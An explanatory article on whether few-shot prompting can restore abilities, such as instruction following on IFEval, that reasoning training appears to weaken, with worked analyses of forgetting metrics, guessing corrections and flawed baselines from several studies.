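# Few-shot examples as a way to recover abilities that reasoning training appears to suppress

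## Reasoning training, few-shot prompting and the question of lost abilities

Reasoning training is fine-tuning meant to make a language model reason step by step before it answers. It can greatly raise a model's scores in mathematics and programming, but it sometimes lowers scores on largely unrelated tasks, such as keeping to a word limit. Few-shot prompting means placing a few solved examples of a task in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). These examples sometimes recover part of the lost score, which suggests that the weights still supported the ability after reasoning training.

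DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shows the pattern. DeepSeek trained this model, which has about 1.5 billion weights, to imitate reasoning text from its much larger model R1. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. When answering directly, the model satisfied 16.8% of the constraints, compared with 35.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant of the same size and family. An instruction to think step by step lowered the figure to 13.7%. Four examples, built from typical mistakes and their corrections, raised it to 22.0%.

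There is little direct evidence on whether such a rise means that the training had suppressed an ability without destroying it, and the evidence is mixed. In the same experiment, the 7-billion-weight version rose from 25.1% to 30.1% with examples, but this was only about as high as the 30.9% it scored when it wasn't asked to think aloud. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned but not reasoning-trained, fell from 77.3% to 44.5%. Studies that gave reasoning-trained models worked examples on hard mathematics and science questions have conflicting results. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports higher accuracy with five examples for DeepSeek's distilled models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports lower accuracy when the examples contain long reasoning, and *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) found no gain on a mathematics test at any number of examples. All three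 measured skills that reasoning training is supposed to improve, so they are only indirect evidence about skills it may have harmed.

### How a model comes to reason

Training begins with pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position predicts the next token from the ones before it. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, pretraining adjusts the weights Θ to maximise

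L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the i-th token and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. The result is a base model. It has absorbed grammar, facts and a great many task formats, but it continues text, and a question typed into it may draw a second question instead of an answer.

In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce chosen target text. Many developers then add preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people, or another model, rate more highly. Models with "Instruct" in their names have usually been through one or both of these stages.

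In reasoning training by SFT, the target text contains a long worked solution, called the chain of thought, before the answer. A recorded chain of thought is a reasoning trace. Training on traces written by a stronger model is a kind of distillation. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that the training data for reasoning models is typically heavy in mathematics. Very little of it therefore trains a model to obey a word limit or avoid commas.

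The other main route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't require example solutions to imitate. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program checks each final answer and returns a reward, such as +1 or −1. The widely used GRPO algorithm then makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own account of its large model, describes combining both routes: SFT on a few thousand conversational reasoning examples, reinforcement learning, more SFT on reasoning and non-reasoning data together, and a last round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. The small distilled models went through much less. That may matter for side effects, because SFT tends to lower performance outside the training distribution and later reinforcement learning recovers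 some of the drop, according to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*.

Whichever route developers take, they start from a checkpoint, the parent model, and can either change all of its weights or train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product, so the model runs on W + BA. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Removing the adapter restores the parent exactly, so the parent's abilities are not lost, but whether the combined weights W + BA still support them is an open question.

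Most reasoning-trained models write their chain of thought in a thinking block, between two special markers, and put the answer for the user after it. Of the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested, 19 did this. The block can run to thousands of tokens, which puts the final answer far from the instruction. Fu and colleagues suggest that this distance is one reason why models that reason at length break more instructions.

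### Asking with examples and asking many times

A zero-shot prompt contains a task without solved examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some solved examples, called shots. The shots may show only questions and answers, or also the reasoning between them. They affect the model only while they are in the prompt and don't change its weights. This makes them useful as a diagnostic, because the model achieves any improvement with the same weights it had without the examples.

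Another way to look for an ability without changing the weights is to sample the model repeatedly. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.05, 64 attempts yield at least one success about 96% of the time. A model can therefore fail a problem on a single attempt even though it is able to solve it.

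Researchers have mostly used this measure to ask what reinforcement learning adds. Hu and colleagues note that base models often catch up with their reasoning-trained versions at large k, though some of the work they survey finds solutions that the base model never produces. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong at first and its trained version got right, and samples the base model 64 times on each. It concludes that short training mainly draws out what the base model could already do, while longer training can add a modest amount of new reasoning. Researchers can use the same method to test for a suspected loss by sampling the reasoning-trained model on the task it now seems to fail. Multiple-choice tasks need care because guessing can look like ability. On a question with four options, random answers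 include the right one 99% of the time in 16 tries.

### Erased, suppressed or never impaired

If reasoning training has erased an ability, the model would have to relearn it, so a handful of examples should help little unless the task is simple enough for the examples to teach. The nearest evidence is indirect, because it comes from a model that never had the ability rather than one that lost it. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model trained on material restricted to the elementary-school curriculum. Hand-written worked solutions in the prompt made its responses shorter and more like the examples. They brought modest gains on elementary problems and none on problems from later grades.

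A suppressed ability is one that the weights still support but that ordinary prompts no longer bring out. If reasoning training has suppressed an ability, a few examples should raise the trained model's score by more than they raise its parent's. The comparison with the parent matters because examples can also help models that have lost nothing. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), which concerns instruction tuning, reports that examples raised one base model's pass@20 on medical calculations from 52% to 72% but lowered another's from 62% to 46%.

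Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, produced suppression and erasure and observed them separately. They pretrained models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, six in one version, and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The share of the three deleted expansions in the models' output quickly dropped from one half to nearly zero. But when deleted expansions appeared in the context, the models still interpreted them and predicted what came next almost as well as the grammar allows. That ability also decayed, but only after orders of magnitude more training. This was ordinary SFT on toy data, though a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language behaved similarly. If reasoning training works the same way, a lightly trained model is a better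 candidate for recovery than a heavily trained one.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model the facts in a set of invented biographies and then trained it on new ones. Its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and later declined for good. A low score at one point in such a run could mean that the model still stores the facts but fails to recall them, or that it has lost them.

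If few-shot examples fail to restore an ability, that also doesn't prove the ability was erased. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that a later round of instruction training stopped 9-billion-parameter models from opening their thinking block, though here the question is about abilities lost after reasoning training. A few training updates on how to reason restored the reasoning, but test-time interventions, such as forcing the block open, did not. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which few-shot prompting relies on. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model for better zero-shot accuracy on humanities questions reduced its few-shot accuracy on them. Such a model could keep an ability and still fail to respond to examples of it.

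The remaining possibility is that the training never impaired the ability and the test was faulty. A scoring program may mark correct answers wrong because they are in an unexpected format, or a length limit may cut the model off inside its thinking block. Examples that show the expected format, or a shorter way to answer, will then raise the score just as they would if the ability were suppressed, so somebody has to read the outputs to find out which explanation is right.

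The baseline can also be wrong, as it is for DeepSeek's small model. *AALC* (2025), a paper on shortening chains of thought, identifies the parent of the Qwen distillations as Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model. The baseline, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is a sibling with instruction tuning that the parent never had. On a test by Fu and colleagues that adds constraints to mathematics problems, DeepSeek's distilled model met every constraint in 17.1% of prompts, compared with 7.6% for the instruction-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math. That version is also a sibling, so the result is not conclusive, but the 19-point gap on IFEval may reflect little or no real loss. Other models do score lower than their true parents. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models trained on mathematical reasoning traces with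 the checkpoints they came from, and found that average IFEval accuracy fell from 71.3% to 52.7%.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Even with a sound test and the right parent model, a recovery is ambiguous because examples can help in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows from what the inputs look like and the set of labels, then applies what it learned in pretraining. It does not use the pairing of each input with its label. In task learning, the model learns a new input-output rule from those pairings.

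Suppose a prompt contains three labelled sentences about a restaurant and then asks for the label of a fourth, "The waiter was rude."

| Sentence in the prompt | Familiar labels | Familiar labels at random | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful. | positive | negative | J |
| We waited an hour and the food was cold. | negative | positive | V |
| I would gladly eat there again. | positive | positive | J |

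With familiar labels, a model can answer "negative" either by recognising the task or by learning from the pairings in the examples. If the same labels are assigned at random, a model that only recognises the task still answers "negative", because the restaurant remarks and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to indicate sentiment. With the arbitrary labels J and V, the model has to use the pairings to arrive at V, since recognising the task gives it no basis for choosing between the letters. This doesn't separate the two abilities perfectly, because a model could recognise sentiment and learn only which letter stands for which, but it would still have to learn that from the examples.

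*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) compares correct labels with random ones to gauge how far a model relies on recognizing a task rather than learning it from the examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that different attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, are responsible for the two processes. On longer problems, the equivalent of a random label is a perturbed worked example. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 71.0% of easy logic problems zero-shot, 79.7% with eight correct examples and 80.1% with all eight perturbed. The improvement in that test hardly depended on whether the examples were correct.

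If few-shot examples restore a reasoning-trained model's score through task recognition, the ability was still in the weights, so training had not erased it for that task. Task learning leaves erasure possible, because the model may have learned the rule afresh from the examples. Instruction-following tests have no labels to shuffle, but a tester can approximate that check by showing examples that respect a word limit and then asking for an answer in lowercase. A gain cannot come from copying the lowercase rule, but it could still come from a faulty test if the model recognised only where to put its answer from the examples.

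## Checking that reasoning training has weakened an ability

Before trying to recover an ability, a tester has to establish that reasoning training weakened it, which requires comparing the trained model with the model it was trained from. Both models should get the same items, prompt and decoding settings (such as the length limit and the randomness in choosing each token), and the same program should score their answers.

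Scores copied from different papers rarely meet these conditions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an IFEval score of 69.2% for the base model Qwen3-14B-Base, while *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.2% for the same model. Both scores are the share of individual instructions the model followed under IFEval's strict rule, but the model always chose the most probable next token in the first paper and sampled with some randomness in the second. Comparing the base model's score from the first paper with a trained model's score from the second would show a five-point loss even if training had changed nothing.

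Using the same prompt for both models can put a base model at a disadvantage, because it tends to continue text instead of answering. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore gave base models a few examples to show them the answer format, and tested trained models zero-shot. When they had earlier tested every model zero-shot, models with extra pretraining on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they put their answers inside code. Few-shot prompts removed much of this apparent loss. But a study of few-shot recovery that gives examples to only one of the two models can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the examples. It needs scores for both the parent and the trained model, each with and without examples.

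### Why an average can hide a loss

Suppose a parent and its reasoning-trained version answer the same six questions, with these invented results:

| Question | Parent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Mongolia? | right | right |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | right | wrong |
| When did the Suez Canal open? | right | wrong |
| What is 17 × 24? | wrong | right |
| What is the next prime after 89? | wrong | right |
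| Which is the longest river in Bolivia? | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The average score is unchanged, but the trained model now misses two factual questions it used to get right and solves two calculations it used to get wrong. The improvement in arithmetic doesn't help users who ask factual questions, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*.

Harmon and colleagues therefore count changes item by item. Forgetting, F, is the share of items that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards:

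F = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[item i right before and wrong after]

Here N is the number of items, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Backward transfer is the share of items that went from wrong to right. In the invented table, forgetting and backward transfer are both 2/6, or 33%. The change in the average equals backward transfer minus forgetting, so the average stays level when the two are equal, even if both are large.

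Some of these changes are noise. Suppose 60 of IFEval's 541 prompts change from pass to fail after training and 40 change from fail to pass. The net loss is 20 prompts, or 3.7 percentage points. If training had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the difference would have a standard error of about √(60 + 40) = 10 prompts. A net loss of 20 is two standard errors, which is about the smallest loss worth taking seriously from a single run.

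### The correction for guessing

Multiple-choice tests add another kind of noise, because a model can guess an answer correctly before training and guess wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. On a four-option test, three guesses miss for each one that hits. If accuracy is A, the share of all items that the model got right by luck is then

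x = (1 − A) / (k − 1)

For an item to count as forgotten by chance, the model must have guessed it correctly before training and got it wrong afterwards. With accuracy A₀ before and A₁ after, the method estimates the share of such items, and subtracts it, as follows:

F_chance = (1 − A₀)/(k − 1) × (1 − A₁)

F_true = F − F_chance, or 0 if the result is negative

The same amount comes off backward transfer. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. Lucky guesses made up 6.7% of items before training, and 30% of that is 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

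The correction can be too small. It multiplies the lucky guesses by the error rate on all items, although a model is much more likely to fail on an item that it can only guess. For example, a model might know 60% of the answers both before and after training and make fresh guesses on the other 40%, with a 25% chance of getting each one right. Its accuracy stays at 70%, and 7.5% of items go from right to wrong by luck alone. The formula subtracts only 3%, so it reports 4.5% forgetting although the model has forgotten nothing. A corrected figure of three or four percent may therefore be very weak evidence of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times and compared their measure with a stricter one that counts only items on which two runs agree. The two measures were highly correlated, which supports the ranking of results more than their exact size.

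A model can only forget answers that its parent got right without guessing, so they also report the maximum possible forgetting. This is (kA₀ − 1)/(k − 1), where A₀ is the parent's accuracy and k is the number of answer options. For a parent with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, the maximum is 60%.

### What reasoning-trained models forget

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 small tests, most of them multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. They call forgetting below 10% low, from 10% to 20% moderate, and anything above that high. These are some of their totals for reasoning training, corrected for guessing:

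| Trained model | Parent | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 74.3% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.0% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1% | 8.7% | 14.3% |
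| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 54.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |

The problem in the invented table also occurs in a real model, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1. Its average score rose by 1.4 points, but it began to fail on 7.7% of the items.

The s1.1 models, trained on a small set of reasoning traces, showed little forgetting. Among models trained on a lot of data, those with broad training data showed less forgetting than those trained mainly on code or mathematics. Forgetting also varied by subject. In the "culture" category, the parent of R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 79.1% of items right, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed forgetting on 29.0% of items, but the category has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning.

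These figures don't establish that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure also counts knowledge that the model still has but no longer produces. They found that some outputs from the code-trained models gave a number where the question asked for a letter, and others put the answer inside a Python program. They used a second model to extract such answers, which mainly corrected the outliers.

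### Losses in following instructions

Large losses also appear in instruction following, which Harmon and colleagues didn't test directly. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared four distilled models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. They measured the share of IFEval prompts for which a model's response met every requirement. All four models scored lower than their parents, and s1.1-32B lost the most points. The paper reports a 47.38% drop for s1.1-32B in its text, but its results table lists scores of 77.26% for the parent and 37.34% for s1.1-32B, a drop of 39.9 points, or 51.7% of the parent's score.

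Scores on other measures fell by very different amounts. On MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended conversation out of 10, s1.1-32B scored 7.98 and its parent scored 8.32. So the model could still hold a reasonable conversation while breaking many explicit requirements. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a prompt required the response to end with a particular phrase. R1-Distill-Llama-70B worked out suitable content in its chain of thought, but failed because it added the word "the" to its last sentence.

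They then varied how the models thought, without changing any weights. In one mode, they closed the thinking block immediately, so the model answered without reasoning. In another, they let the model reason as usual, had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise the reasoning, and put the summary into the thinking block for the model to answer from. The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts that each model passed.

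| Trained model | Parent | Usual thinking | No thinking | Summarised thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 67.84 | 32.72 | 33.27 | 28.10 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 77.26 | 54.16 | 37.34 | 47.87 |
| s1.1-32B | 77.26 | 37.34 | 42.33 | 54.16 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.83 | 75.60 | 63.22 | 70.79 |

For s1.1-32B, summarised thinking closed 42% of the gap to the parent. This improved the model's earlier score by 45%, not the 59.74% given in the paper's text. The weights didn't change, so they must still have supported at least part of the missing performance. It is harder to tell how much, because GPT-4o may have drawn attention to requirements that the model's own reasoning had neglected. Skipping the reasoning, which involves no such help, closed only 12% of the gap.

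The other three models got worse with summaries, so summaries are not a general remedy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that overlong reasoning causes the decline, since responses that were worse than the parent model's tended to follow longer chains of thought. On IFEval, however, their figures show the reverse for both OpenThinker models.

Some of these losses may also be overstated. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, s1.1-32B scored 43.77% and its parent 67.07%, but with summarised thinking s1.1-32B scored 69.61%. Harmon and colleagues, who allowed up to 32,768 tokens and specified the answer format in detail, found that the same model had improved on science and technology questions, from 76.5% to 82.2% after correction for guessing. It seems unlikely that the model had lost a third of its parent's knowledge. More probably, something in the test or in the model's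 usual way of thinking kept it from giving answers it could produce, so a tester has to rule out a faulty score before measuring recovery.

### A teacher that does worse than its students

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found much smaller losses after training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning traces. Some traces came from DeepSeek's R1 and some from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The researchers compared results on IFEval and on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages.

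| Model | IFEval | MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 78.7 | 42.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 42.5 | 19.1 |
| Trained on 17,000 R1 traces, all weights | 77.8 | 33.7 |
| Trained on 17,000 R1 traces, LoRA | 78.4 | 38.7 |
| Trained on 17,000 QwQ traces, all weights | 75.8 | 33.0 |
| Trained on 7,000 QwQ traces, all weights | 70.6 | 30.1 |

QwQ's scores are about half those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the difference may not be due to reasoning training, because Li, Cao and colleagues don't show that QwQ started from that model. If it started from a base model, it may never have had the instruction tuning that it appears to have lost. Zhao and colleagues tested the later release, QwQ-32B, and found that it passed 75.60% of IFEval prompts. They list no parent model for it, while Harmon and colleagues treat the base version of Qwen2.5-32B as its parent.

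The models trained by Li, Cao and colleagues do have a known parent model, so their losses are easier to interpret. Those trained on R1's traces lost less than one point on IFEval. Those trained on QwQ's traces lost between 3 and 8 points but still scored far above QwQ, so imitating its reasoning didn't pass on most of its weakness. Losses on MGSM were larger, at 4 to 12 points across all the trained models, and testing only on IFEval would have missed them.

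s1.1-32B has the same parent as the models of Li, Cao and colleagues, and its developers also trained it to imitate long reasoning. Yet it failed most IFEval prompts, while their models scored almost as well as before training. Differences in training data, prompts and scoring could all contribute. A loss measured in one distilled model is therefore weak evidence of a similar loss in another, even when both have the same parent.

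### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same problems

Comparisons of published models leave many such differences uncontrolled. Huan and colleagues removed most of them by training Qwen3-14B-Base in different ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with correct final answers. They made one version with the larger model's thinking and another without it. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. These are the scores in percent:

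| Test | Parent | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Supervised training on reasoning traces improved competition mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but lowered the IFEval score by 27 points. The version trained without thinking lost just as much, so long reasoning can't be the whole explanation. But on MC-TACO, only the version trained with thinking fell sharply. The HaluEval scores are suspicious. Guessing between the test's two options would score about 50%, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program failed to find an answer in most responses.

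Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model's predictions from the parent's. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.283 for SFT without thinking and 0.019 for reinforcement learning. In one example, an SFT model's response to a request for a resignation email contained 158 tokens that were not the parent's most probable token at that position, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The reinforcement-trained model's response contained 14 such tokens.

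Their summary measure, the Transferability Index, is less useful for judging a loss. It divides the average relative change on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, SFT without thinking has an index of −250 and SFT with thinking has −41, even though SFT without thinking has the higher average score (29.0% against 21.1%). Its index is lower because the divisor, its gain in mathematics, was small. A tester measuring how much a model lost should report the change in score directly.

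The contrast may also have less to do with reinforcement learning itself than the first version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* suggested. The 2026 conference version attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it generated itself, and reports that this holds whether the training signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. Imitating another model's solutions is off-policy, and so is most distillation. This could help explain why Harmon and colleagues, who compared released models with different parents and training data, saw no consistent difference between the two methods.

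### Losses that shrink as training continues

Huan and colleagues trained their SFT models for only one and a half passes over the data. Ren and colleagues first reproduced the loss of ability with a similarly short run, training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions. Its mathematics scores improved, but its scores on IFEval and a test of open-ended responses got worse. They then trained for eight passes, testing the model along the way. Scores on instruction following, science and programming dipped early and then recovered, and the final IFEval score was 68.9%, above the parent model's 64.2%. Testing only an early checkpoint would therefore have shown a loss that further training removed.

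Repetition seems to matter more than the number of training updates. In a comparison with 640 updates in each run, one pass through the full data in small batches gave an IFEval score of 59.8%, below the parent model's. Eight passes through an eighth of the data, with the same batch size, gave 63.4%. The main run made eight passes through all the data in larger batches and reached 68.9%.

Response length is a rough sign of where a model is in this process. It rose steeply at the start of training and then fell as scores recovered, and scores tended to be weakest when responses were longest. If a reasoning-trained model writes very long responses and scores poorly on unrelated tasks, its training may have ended too early. Where developers have released several checkpoints, a tester can check this by running the same items on each.

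Recovery was not universal. InternLM2.5-20B, a base model from another developer, fell from 51.1% to 46.9% on IFEval by the end of training, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed little or no gain on any test. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality left Qwen3-14B-Base at 52.8%, with little or no rebound. Training for 16 passes through the data at a high learning rate that never decreased eventually lowered scores again, including in mathematics. All three main models became less resistant to harmful requests even as their reasoning improved.

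The experiments also began from base models, whereas s1.1-32B and the OpenThinker models began from instruction-tuned ones. A base model that gets better at following instructions during reasoning training may be acquiring a skill it only partly had, while an instruction-tuned model has to keep a skill it already learned. Ren and colleagues chose base models partly to avoid mixing the two. Their result shows that an early checkpoint is poor evidence of a lasting loss, but not whether longer training would have restored what s1.1-32B lost.

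## Ruling out a faulty zero-shot score

Examples can raise a model's score without restoring any ability, because they can make up for faults in the test. Suppose the question is "Pens cost £2 for 3. How much do 12 pens cost?" and the scoring program takes the last number in the response as the answer. A model that can do this sum may still get it wrong. It may write "£8 for all 12 pens", so that the program reads 12. It may answer £6 without working through the sum. Or it may work out £8, start checking its work, and reach the token limit before giving an answer. One solved example in the prompt could fix any of these failures: "Apples cost £1 for 4. How much do 20 apples cost? 20 apples make 5 groups of 4, at £1 each. The answer is 5." The example shows where the answer goes, starts the model reasoning and keeps the response short.

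### A very low starting score

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* reports gains large enough to raise this suspicion. On MATH, a test of high-school competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 14.4% with only the problem in the prompt and 55.4% with five solved examples. But DeepSeek reports 83.9% for the same model without examples. The table compares the study's MATH scores with those DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1*, all in percent.

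| Distilled model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Five examples | DeepSeek's score (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 14.4 | 37.7 | 55.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 29.4 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 92.8 |
| Llama-8B | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.3 | 61.5 | 72.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 94.3 |

The test sets may differ. DeepSeek used MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems, while the study refers only to MATH, which has 5,000 test problems. That is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 70 points, and a similar discrepancy appears on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition that both used. There the smallest model scored 3.3% in the study with the problem alone and 6.7% with five examples, compared with 28.9% in DeepSeek's tests.

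The prompts are a more likely cause. For the Qwen-based models, the study's direct prompt was "Question:", the problem, and "Answer:". It left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's in training. It also didn't ask for reasoning or specify an answer format. DeepSeek's prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box, which a program can find easily.

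The Llama-based model's prompt used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:", which is closer to a chat format. With the problem alone, it beat the Qwen-based models with 14 and 32 billion weights by more than 20 points, although it scores below both in DeepSeek's tests. On AIME, adding five examples lowered its score from 36.7% to 23.3%. The model with the most chat-like prompt had by far the best baseline and gained least from examples, but the labels may not be the whole explanation because the model families differ too.

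Response lengths also suggest a problem with the zero-shot score. With the direct prompt, many MATH responses had fewer than 30 "thinking tokens". The study counted the tokens before a phrase such as "the answer is", not those in the thinking block, so a low count suggests that the model answered almost at once. DeepSeek warns that its R1 models sometimes skip their reasoning by leaving the thinking block empty, which can lower their performance. With five examples, many correct responses had about 100 thinking tokens. The models seem to have imitated the short solutions in the examples instead of returning to the long reasoning they were trained to produce.

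Other responses were extremely long. On AIME, the smallest model used phrases like "wait" and "hold on" an average of 838 times per problem. With responses limited to 32,768 tokens, that is at least one every 39 tokens on average. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* interprets this as overthinking caused by reasoning training. As support, it shows that the distilled Llama model pays more attention to words like "Wait" and "double-check" than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does. However, that comparison uses a single sentence, and the distilled model was trained from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself.

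A simpler explanation is that some responses got stuck repeating the same text. The study used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more often. DeepSeek therefore sampled with some randomness and averaged the results of 64 attempts at each AIME problem.

The token limit may have caused failures on easier tests. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the study allowed only 2,048 tokens, and the smallest model scored 5.7% when given only the problem. A model that kept checking its work could easily reach that limit before answering. The study doesn't state a limit for MATH.

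On MATH, adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" gave the four Qwen-based models between 57% and 96% of the gain they got from five solved examples. The example solution that the study prints for MATH begins with the same sentence, puts its answer in a box and ends with "The answer is". The five-example prompt therefore changed the cue to reason, the answer format and the length of the solution at once.

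A tester should also specify what a "direct" score means. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) uses separate baselines for asking a model to answer directly and forcing it to, since a model may reason even when the prompt asks it not to. The direct prompt in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* neither asked for nor forced a direct answer, so its baseline mixes immediate answers with very long ones.

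The study doesn't isolate these causes, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Examples may have helped the smallest model in some further way, since it scored 17.7 points higher with them than with the step-by-step sentence. But the study gives no accuracy figures for the parent models, so its results show only that examples can make up for a poor prompt, not that they can restore a suppressed ability.

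### Is one example really best?

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* also tested zero to five examples on AIME and concluded that one is best. The paper gives percentages, but because there are only 30 problems, the table shows the number solved to make the size of the differences easier to see. The last column converts DeepSeek's published zero-shot averages to the same scale.

| Distilled model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | DeepSeek, no examples |
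|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 2 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 3 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 21.8 |

One example gave the best result for three of the models and tied with four examples for the other. The paper describes one example as the best setting "across all datasets and models", but the table covers one dataset and four of the study's seven models. The differences are also small. For the largest model, one example beat five by 17 problems to 13, a difference of about one standard error if the two results are independent. One example beat two for every model, which is more consistent, but the second example may have been a poor one.

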